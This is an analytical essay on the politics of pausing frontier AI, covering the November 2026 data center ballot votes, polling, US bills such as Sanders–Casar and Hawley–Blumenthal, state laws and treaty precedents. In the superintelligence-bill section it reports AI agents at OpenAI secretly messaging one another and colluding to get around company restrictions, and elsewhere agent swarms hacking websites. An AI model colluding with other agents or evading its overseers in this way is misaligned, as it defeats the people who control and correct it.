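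If the programs did help, they helped a law that already existed. Voters in 2024 could see the buses, whereas voters in 2018 had only a promise of spending. An AI package's programs would therefore probably do more to protect a pause against a repeal referendum than to help it win an election in the first place. Even that protection would be limited in Congress, where members can vote for repeal as part of a larger bill, as they did with the clean energy credits in 2025.

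### The data center votes of November 2026

Voters have also decided directly on data centers, a physical part of AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers.

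The measures varied in strength. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 approved measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. Five of these were complete bans and twelve were partial bans. In the other contests, voters opposed data centers by voting no, for example on advisory questions in Illinois. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury among the Ohio towns that banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts.

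These results support the narrow strategy. Many of the measures were strict, and they won without a jobs program or shared wealth. Voters turned down the construction work and tax revenue that data centers bring, partly because of concerns about electricity bills, local control and land use, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also cites pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

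However, the measures reached the ballot in places where people had already organized against data centers or where a particular project had provoked a fight. Towns that welcomed data centers had little reason to hold a vote, so the 40 wins are weaker evidence of how the average town would vote. Supporters of a local ban also give up little. They lose some tax revenue, but they can use the same AI services as before because the company will build somewhere else. Companies could not get around a national pause by building elsewhere in the country.

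The votes can't show what a positive program would have done either, because no town voted on the same ban with and without one. When 80 or 90 percent of a proposal's natural supporters are already convinced, adding a program can win little extra support. A bill in Congress is in the opposite position, because it needs support from people whose own towns may have no data center to object to.

### What polls say about slowing AI

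Large majorities favor caution in polls. Trapnell reports an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent chose developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe.

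The wording of these questions affects the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI by averaging answers to three statements. Two favor slowing it, through public campaigns or regulation, and the third opposes regulation that slows it. Including both sides helps offset the tendency of some people to agree with any statement in a survey. The study's measure of support for banning advanced AI lacks this balance because all three of its statements favor a ban, including one for a global ban on data centers large enough to train systems smarter than humans.

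None of these questions includes a package. No published survey experiment since 2025 appears to have tested an AI pause or an AI treaty with and without other provisions such as income support, public research or shared benefits. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study in which people choose between two proposals for regulating AI in a particular area. The proposals differ in features such as whether they aim to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. The study can show what kind of regulation people prefer, but not whether adding a jobs program would make them more willing to accept a pause.

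A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group of respondents a proposal for a pause, another the same pause with a program, and a third the program alone, then ask whether they would vote for it over no change. The third group's answers would show whether the program was popular by itself, which the 2021 climate study did not measure. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each, or nearly 5,000 in total. Half of each group could also read the strongest arguments against the proposal before answering, since a real bill would face them.

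### Why polls overstate votes

Polls usually ask about a policy without mentioning what it would cost. In a review of research on climate policy, Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) find that support falls when voters consider the costs, and note that lawmakers know this. Someone who agrees that AI should slow down may have pictured an inconvenience to technology companies. They might answer differently after reading that a drastic pause could cut the value of their retirement fund by a quarter, as the investor's estimate implies.

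Campaigns tell voters those prices. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor estimate that the campaigns in Washington lowered support for the two carbon measures by about 20 percentage points compared with what surveys had suggested. If opponents of an AI pause could do the same, support would fall from 71 to 51 percent in Ohio and from 64 to 44 percent in the Future of Life Institute's poll. This is only an illustration, because carbon taxes raise the price of gasoline, which people buy every week, while the costs of an AI pause are harder to see. That may be why the November votes held up well against opposition.

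Survey experiments can overstate the effect of a program in the same way. Respondents who read that a package includes retraining assume it will happen. In an election, voters also hear that the program is wasteful or that the money will go elsewhere. The Spanish coal deal raised the governing party's vote by 1.8 points, far less than the 12 points the 2019 survey attributed to economic measures. The two figures measure different things, since people vote for a party for many reasons, but the smaller one is a better guide to what a senator might gain at the next election.

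National averages also obscure a package's effect on the voters who matter most to a given senator. Suppose a jobs program raises support for a pause by 20 points among Democrats and by 2 among Republicans. The average gain is 11 points in a country divided evenly between them, 8 in a state where Republicans outnumber Democrats two to one, and about 2 among that state's Republican primary voters. If the pause still needs votes from Republican senators who fear their primaries more than the general election, the program does little to win them.

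Lawmakers may also underestimate public support, as research cited by Bergquist shows members of Congress do with their constituents' support for climate policy. Gazmararian and colleagues note that interest groups spend heavily to distort what politicians believe the public wants. A popular package can then fail because lawmakers don't know it is popular. Ballot results are harder to misrepresent than polls. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race on November 3 after making data centers a central part of his campaign, and Trapnell reports that he called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Other senators can see that result without commissioning a survey, but it concerns data centers and isn't evidence of whether voters would want a pause to come with a jobs program.

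## AI bills in the United States: narrow ones, broad ones and their supporters

Congress has never voted on an AI pause, so there is no record of how many members would support one on its own or only as part of a package. The closest evidence is the bills members have written, who endorsed or attacked them, and the weaker laws three states have passed. The table lists the main national proposals.

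| Proposal | Halt or cap on development | What it adds | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | No new AI data centers until Congress passes other laws | Worker, safety and environmental laws as conditions; chip export ban | In committee since March 2026 (Senate) and June 2026 (House) |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause until a new agency has rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | New department; push for international agreements | Unveiled September 2026 |
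| Hawley and Blumenthal | None | Mandatory federal testing | In committee since September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Government may block a model if it proves imminent catastrophic risk in court | Preemption of some state laws | Leaked October 2026 |
| Amodei's outline | Government may block risky training; short waits before some new models | Outside testing; evaluators inside companies | Published November 2026 |

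### A pause that ends when Congress passes a program

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25. It would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

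Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to bar new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and require union labor standards and the consent of the surrounding communities. One of the laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

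This bill uses a moratorium on construction to win help for workers, whereas most packages include a benefit to win votes for a restriction. Ending the moratorium would take a new law, which 41 senators could block until it did enough for workers. Those 41 could never pass a jobs program in ordinary times, but with construction stopped they could hold out for one, and companies that wanted to build would have a reason to lobby for it too.

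The conditions cannot bind a later Congress, which could validly end the moratorium without doing anything for workers. The conditions matter only as long as enough senators insist on them. The bill also gives its supporters conflicting interests once it passes. It gives workers their program when the pause ends, rather than ending the program along with the pause, so people who want the pause for safety might come to regret a generous offer to workers.

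That leverage also doesn't help pass the moratorium, which would still need 60 senators and includes no money for workers. An electrician who lost a job at a data center site would have to wait for a later Congress to write an aid program, and the union standards would apply only to data centers built after the moratorium ended.

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine other Democrats. That version went to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, presumably because it would ban exporting AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The additional committee gives the bill another place to stall.

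*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China". *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, presents the bill's export ban as a way to stop a global race. Leicht objects that a ban on new exports cannot affect chips that other countries already own or later learn to make.

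Fetterman objected to the pause itself rather than the conditions attached to it. If other senators felt the same way, a moratorium without conditions would have done no better.

### The superintelligence bill

By September, Sanders had put the pause and the sharing of wealth in separate bills. Cappelletti reports that in June Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, to be paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The Sanders–Casar bill came three months later and did not include such a fund.

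The bill is still broad. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. That clause might cover some systems that companies already have. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that sent one another secret messages and cooperated to get around the company's restrictions. A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

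Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, a kind of support that the moratorium's backers had not publicized. They included a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an enforceable deal with China to end the AI race, declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, opposed the bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

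Both groups objected to the bill's strength. Public money for medical research could partly address ITIF's complaint, but the bill provides none. Casar did tell reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Casar also responded to people in the technology industry who reject a mandatory US pause without an international agreement, saying that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for mandatory rules, but the critics were asking what happens if China doesn't stop. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the US pause would begin without waiting for them.

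Too much else changed between March and September to conclude from Sanders's two bills that dropping the worker conditions brought in the AI researchers. The incident at OpenAI became public in July, and in September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. A bill identical to the March one might have won some of the same endorsements in the fall.

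### Mandatory testing without a pause

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has far fewer parts. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on request. The minimum fine for breaking these rules would be $1 million a day.

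Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. It would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would not let the department block a release because of test results. It bars a developer from releasing a system only if the developer has refused to participate or withheld information, so a company could still sell a model that did terribly on every test. The bill is therefore much weaker than a pause, and it has sponsors from both parties, yet a year after its introduction neither chamber had voted on it.

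Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party in calling for new AI rules at a September 30 hearing, where he promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents.

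Narrower and weaker bills have not passed either. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish guidelines on using AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams points out.

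The testing program also appears in a broad bill, a long draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. One of its titles has almost the same section headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and others deal with children's safety online and AI companions for minors. Congress has passed neither version, and its leaders scheduled no vote on either. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether breadth helps, but it suggests that size was not the main obstacle.

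### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Another group of proposals offers AI companies preemption of state laws in return for accepting federal safety rules. This is a side payment to the companies being regulated, and it costs the government no money.

The Great American AI Act, the broad June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, made this trade. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that the draft also included parts of several bipartisan bills, on subjects including AI education, the workforce, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists cybersecurity and international standards. Adding other members' bills is a standard way to gain supporters, and the education and workforce provisions came fairly close to a positive program.

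Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the bill anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it in that form, and wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The workforce provisions evidently did not outweigh the labor groups' objections.

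The sponsors then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It has not become law either, despite having six sponsors split evenly between the parties.

The proposed restrictions grew stronger in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

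Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

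Amodei published his outline the next month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A mandatory wait is a small, repeated pause, although Amodei opposes a general one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the largest companies write rules that suit them.

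The value of preemption to a company depends on which laws it removes. Existing state frontier AI laws have largely the same requirements, so replacing them with one federal law would save only a modest amount of paperwork. Protection from stricter laws that states have not yet passed is worth more. A pause supporter who accepts preemption gives up the chance that a large state will restrict frontier training when Congress won't. If Congress later weakened or repealed the federal rules but left the preemption in force, states could not replace them with their own. Drafters could reduce that risk by making the preemption expire whenever the federal restriction does.

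### Why the state laws passed

State legislatures have passed more AI legislation than Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, and those that became law were modest and matched what companies already did.

California provides the closest comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two AI bills in consecutive years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

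| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must write a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Companies must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both contained the same positive program, a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law, and the difference between them was how much they demanded of companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and many of the complaints concerned its liability for harm that other people might do with a model. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly requires companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days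 and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 was also slightly narrower, since SB 1047 had included rules for cloud providers. Newsom had also partly shaped SB 53, which drew on a report of recommendations he had requested from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047 the year before.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed, also puts its main duties on the largest developers, so his objection to coverage can't explain why he treated the two bills differently. The difference in the bills' strength can explain it.

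New York's RAISE Act went through the same change within a single bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Companies will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect in January 2027.

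Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits had been among the stricter requirements of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed less than two years earlier, in 2024.

These cases suggest that the laws passed because they were weak. Passing a bill was also easier in these three states than in Congress, because Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in each, and no bill needed 60 percent of a senate to end debate. The pivotal decision was usually the governor's. None of the laws stops anyone from training a stronger model, so their success gives little reason to expect an equally narrow pause to pass.

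### Whether both parties' populists could carry a pause

Shortly after the March moratorium bill, Leicht predicted that the alliance of the populist left and right behind it would put off moderates and could at best achieve a US halt without a treaty. He points out that earlier agreement between Sanders and Hawley, on issues such as capping credit card interest rates, has led to few laws.

The two wings helped defeat the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. Leicht thinks that success does not carry over to a pause, because people can vote against a measure for quite different reasons. To pass one, they would have to agree on who must stop, for how long and what would end the pause.

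Some advocates accept that a pause bill will fail but hope it will make milder rules look reasonable. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Leicht replies that the effect requires moderates who share the movement's goal, and he saw none in the spring. Moderate Democrats such as Fetterman and Mark Warner attacked the moratorium within hours, and he predicted that condemning a pause would become an easy way for politicians to show they were not against technology or growth.

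Pause supporters answered that he was assuming the political climate would stay much the same, when concern about AI was growing faster than concern about any other issue. They also said he should judge a bill by whether it deals with the danger, not by whether it passes. They added that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people worried about catastrophe should join it and try to steer it.

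Events since then have favored the supporters' view of the political climate. By the fall, the heads of several leading AI companies had backed a slowdown, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block models, and Amodei had proposed one too. These are milder versions of the March bill's proposals, and the people behind them are not populists. The radical flank may have helped, though hacking by AI agents and the warnings from employees would explain the shift just as well. Leicht's prediction about moderates also has some support, since Amodei rejects a general pause in the same essay where he proposes the waits.

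Crises can change what Congress passes. Solender notes that after the January 6 attack and the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Congress passed large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws with votes from both parties. Two of the three laws handed out money, as a positive program would, and none halted an industry.

The bills so far suggest that people who fear catastrophe can influence a first draft. The March bill contains an export ban, one of the parts that Leicht expected the coalition to trade away, and Sanders and Casar devote their summary almost entirely to superintelligence. But sponsors write a first draft alone. Bargaining begins when a bill needs its last ten or fifteen votes, and no pause bill has come close to that, so it is still unclear whether people who fear catastrophe could shape the details of a final bill.

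Some supporters see national security officials as a safeguard against a badly designed US pause. They expect these officials to object to a unilateral halt, leading the president to either veto it or negotiate an international one. This would require officials powerful enough to delay a popular law while they negotiate, but not inclined to use that power to kill it. The current president seems more likely to veto a pause, which would raise the number of senators it needs to 67 if all of them voted.

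Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and incident reporting, then build a market of independent assessors, and then pass laws targeting the problems the assessors find. The state laws follow the first two steps fairly closely. His critics ask what happens if the assessors conclude that a system is too dangerous to build. If the plan has no answer, it only postpones the argument over a pause, and by then companies may already have the system.

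Smith reports that the election gave Democrats both chambers from January, so they will chair the committees and control which bills get a vote on the Senate floor. The current Congress's bills will expire, so sponsors can change their provisions when they reintroduce them. But some Democratic leaders are critics of a moratorium, and the president can still veto any bill Congress passes.

### Stopping first and deciding the rest later

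Some advocates would ask only for a pause. One of them compares this to dealing with a house fire, where the owner puts the fire out and checks that nothing is still smoldering before assessing the damage, finding out how the fire started and deciding whether to turn the stove back on. On this view, people who want very different futures for AI can still agree to a pause, but a package would force them to argue about those futures first.

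There is a sound reason to keep a bill narrow when additions would divide people who already support the pause. Washington State's proposed 2016 carbon tax lost the support of labor and environmental groups over how it would use the money, and a pause bill could similarly lose supporters over a wealth fund or a jobs guarantee.

The analogy works less well for people who are not yet convinced that a pause is needed. Everyone in a burning house wants the fire out, but many senators see no emergency or think a pause would do more harm than the AI development it stops. They want to know when the pause will end, who will decide and what their states will get in the meantime. The advocate who drew the comparison partly concedes this, saying that these questions can wait unless the uncertainty itself prevents a pause.

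Waiting also weakens bargaining power. The same advocate has a list of reforms to pursue during a pause, including a right to speak to a person at a large company, a right to appeal an automated decision to a human, and payment for personal data. Once the pause was law, companies would have little reason to accept these reforms unless they had to do so before resuming work. The March moratorium is meant to create that condition, while a pause with only a fixed end date would not.

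The commenter who saw limited potential in "Stop AI" as a rallying cry would start with a hopeful offer instead, as Zohran Mamdani did when he won the New York mayoralty by promising to make the city affordable. The commenter advises deciding what AI should do for people and then stopping whatever doesn't fit. The November votes against data centers succeeded without such a promise. But a national pause, unlike a local ban, would mean giving up gains people have been told to expect, and a voter who hopes AI will find a treatment for a sick parent may want to know the plan for finding one.

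## International deals that tie a pause to shared benefits

Unlike a domestic law, a treaty binds only those who agree to it, so an international pause needs the consent of every country able to build frontier AI by itself. Each must prefer the deal to having no deal, and sharing benefits is one way to persuade them. Diplomats have tried this with nuclear weapons, farm trade and the ozone layer. People who want to slow AI disagree about whether sharing benefits would help them.

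### Creating a deal by adding an issue

Issue linkage means making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. In 1979 the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained why this can help. Some agreements would benefit two countries overall but give nearly all the gain to one. That country could pay the other in cash, but governments find such payments hard to defend at home. If a second agreement mostly favors the other country, the two can sign both without any payment.

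The table gives an invented example with two countries, one ahead in AI and one behind. Each number is the value of the terms compared with no deal.

| Terms | Leading country | Following country |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on frontier AI | −1 | +3 |
| Inspections of laboratories | +3 | −1 |
| Cap and inspections | +2 | +2 |
| Cap, inspections and shared research | −1 | +3 |

The leader would reject the cap alone because it would give up its lead, and the follower would reject inspections alone because they would expose its laboratories. Both prefer a deal with the cap and inspections to no deal.

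Adding an issue can also destroy a deal, as James Sebenius showed in a 1983 article on "negotiation arithmetic". In the last row, the leader loses 3 points by sharing research and the follower gains 1. The leader has only 2 points to spare, so it walks away. Negotiators could return to the smaller deal, unless the follower's government has already promised the research to its public or is holding out for it. Each added issue also brings in ministries and lobbies that had no interest in the original talks, and some of them can block ratification.

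The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention combined navigation rights, which the United States wanted badly, with rules that treated deep-seabed minerals as the common property of humanity. Those rules would have required mining companies to share revenue and technology with poorer countries. President Reagan refused to sign because of them, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules and dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, after which most industrial countries joined. The U.S. Senate has still not approved the treaty.

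### Trade talks and alliances

In 2004 the political scientist Christina Davis published a study that tested linkage in real negotiations, using US talks with Japan and the European Union over farm products between 1970 and 1999. Both protected their farmers heavily. Some of the talks covered only farm products, while others were part of a large trade round in which governments had committed to settling farm and industrial trade together. Davis found that this formal link led both Japan and Europe to open their farm markets further.

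Linking rice to other trade issues worked by changing who took part in Japan's domestic debate. When Japan negotiated over rice alone, rice farmers lobbied and hardly anyone opposed them. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, Japan's manufacturers stood to lose better access to foreign markets if the farm talks failed, so they had a reason to press for concessions on food. Japan, which had kept out almost all foreign rice, agreed to import 4 percent of what it consumed, rising to 8 percent over six years.

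An AI deal could win allies in the same way. If the United States and China linked a pause to lower tariffs, companies outside the AI industry would gain from the pause and could lobby against the laboratories. But Davis's result depends on a link that is hard to break. Governments in a trade round had agreed in advance to accept or reject the package as a whole, while a president who promised tariff cuts in return for a pause might cancel them a year later.

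The next trade round shows the drawback of that arrangement. The Doha Round began in 2001 under a rule that nothing would be final until members had agreed on everything. Talks collapsed in 2008, largely over how far countries such as India could raise tariffs to protect farmers from import surges. In 2013 negotiators took out the least controversial part, on customs procedures, and concluded it separately. It came into force in 2017. Even this narrow agreement included a benefit for poorer countries, which could delay some of their obligations until they received help meeting them.

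In a 2012 study, Paul Poast examined whether offering trade benefits makes countries more likely to agree to military alliances. Most earlier evidence on linking issues in negotiations came from signed treaties, which can't show whether linkage made signing more likely. Poast combined a database of concluded alliances with data he collected on failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945. He then matched negotiations in which one side offered trade benefits with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of agreement.

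In a 2013 study of buffer states, small countries lying between rivals, Poast also found that alliances with trade provisions held up better than others. That matters for a pause, which has to last. But matching can account only for differences that a researcher has measured, and governments may have offered trade mostly when they already expected the talks to succeed. Countries also gave up less by signing an alliance than they would by pausing AI, since they did not have to halt their most valuable industry.

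### Peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, paired a restriction with benefits for the countries it restricted. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them. The rest promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised help in developing it, and the five agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

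Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. How much the treaty's benefits contributed to this record is disputed. Many of the countries most able to build a bomb had American or Soviet protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs in the 1970s. Most of these countries might have joined even if the treaty had offered less.

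Sharing civilian nuclear technology also worked against the restriction on weapons, because reactors and trained engineers are useful for making them. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs. Inspections reduce this danger but don't remove it. An AI treaty that offered other countries chips and advanced models would have the same problem, since both are useful for training stronger systems.

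The disarmament promise had a different weakness, the lack of a deadline, and the five countries still have their weapons. States without them have complained about this at treaty conferences for decades, yet in 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, giving up their best chance to make continued membership depend on disarmament. If companies or governments promised to share AI's gains "eventually", the recipients would be equally dependent on goodwill.

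Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that the treaty resembles a possible AI deal because the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. But he pointed out that nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, whereas a government could lose control of its own AI. A president also could not use a nuclear arsenal to win a domestic power struggle, but might use superintelligence to do so. If leaders believed AI posed these dangers, a pause would need less compensation than the nuclear treaty did, because each country would benefit from its own restraint.

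### Paying for substitutes

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under it, governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Poorer countries could wait ten years longer. China and India, which both expected to make many more refrigerators, still stayed out.

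In London in 1990, the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The US government had opposed the fund only weeks earlier, fearing it would set a precedent for climate policy. At the same meeting, the members replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

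Countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly for the money, but also because it barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join became more expensive as membership grew. The sums were small because chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The fund paid for factories to stop using CFCs, so the benefit also helped carry out the restriction, whereas a civilian reactor could undermine the nuclear treaty.

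Members of an AI pause could similarly deny the most advanced chips to any country that refused to join, because only a handful of companies design and make them. But stronger AI has no cheap substitute. A hospital that stops using CFCs can buy another refrigerant, whereas a country that joined the pause would lose the benefits of stronger AI. A fund for medical research or power grids could provide some of those benefits another way, but it would need to be much larger than the ozone fund.

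### Plan A, Plan S and the MIRI treaty

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 that describes what the group thinks governments should do. Its *AI 2040* (2026) calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

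*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the plan's writing, explains its terms clearly. Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can inspect. After an initial halt, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts, they pause and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

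The benefits come from the AI that the plan allows. Americans receive a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth.

The main alternative is a plain halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Its Plan A scenario includes a short version, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) defines Plan S as a halt on all frontier progress lasting at least a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes another version as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

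| | Plan A | Plan S | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Short halt, rising ceiling, then a pause in the mid-2030s | Halt on all frontier progress for a few years or more | Halt on dangerous advances, potentially for decades |
| Benefits | Dividend, rapid growth, shared access to stronger AI | None specified | Continued access to current, safe AI |
| When stronger AI resumes | In stages, as safety evidence allows | Depends on the version | When development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

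MIRI's earlier report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), gives priority to building the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI on demand, which countries could support before they agree that a halt is necessary.

Plan A is broader than Plan S, but it is also weaker, because it lets AI become far more capable than it is today before the long pause begins. Governments might accept it more easily for that reason alone. Supporters of Plan S could add a dividend too, but it would have to come from taxes on today's economy, without the growth that pays for Plan A's dividend.

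### Which plan would win consent

Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S, a plain halt, but doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that it would be unstable and would struggle to win support, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). A halt would require AI companies and their investors to give up their growth for an unknown period. The AI Futures Project expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars of pressure on governments to avoid regulation. Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training and selling stronger models, under inspection.

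Alexander defends the bundle by arguing that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy almost everyone. He says people who want faster growth would get more of it under Plan A than they currently expect, with triple-digit annual rates in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2035. This argument can persuade only people who already expect AI to be that powerful. Someone who expects ordinary growth would be accepting inspections and a ceiling on AI in exchange for benefits that seem implausible. Mowshowitz notes that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

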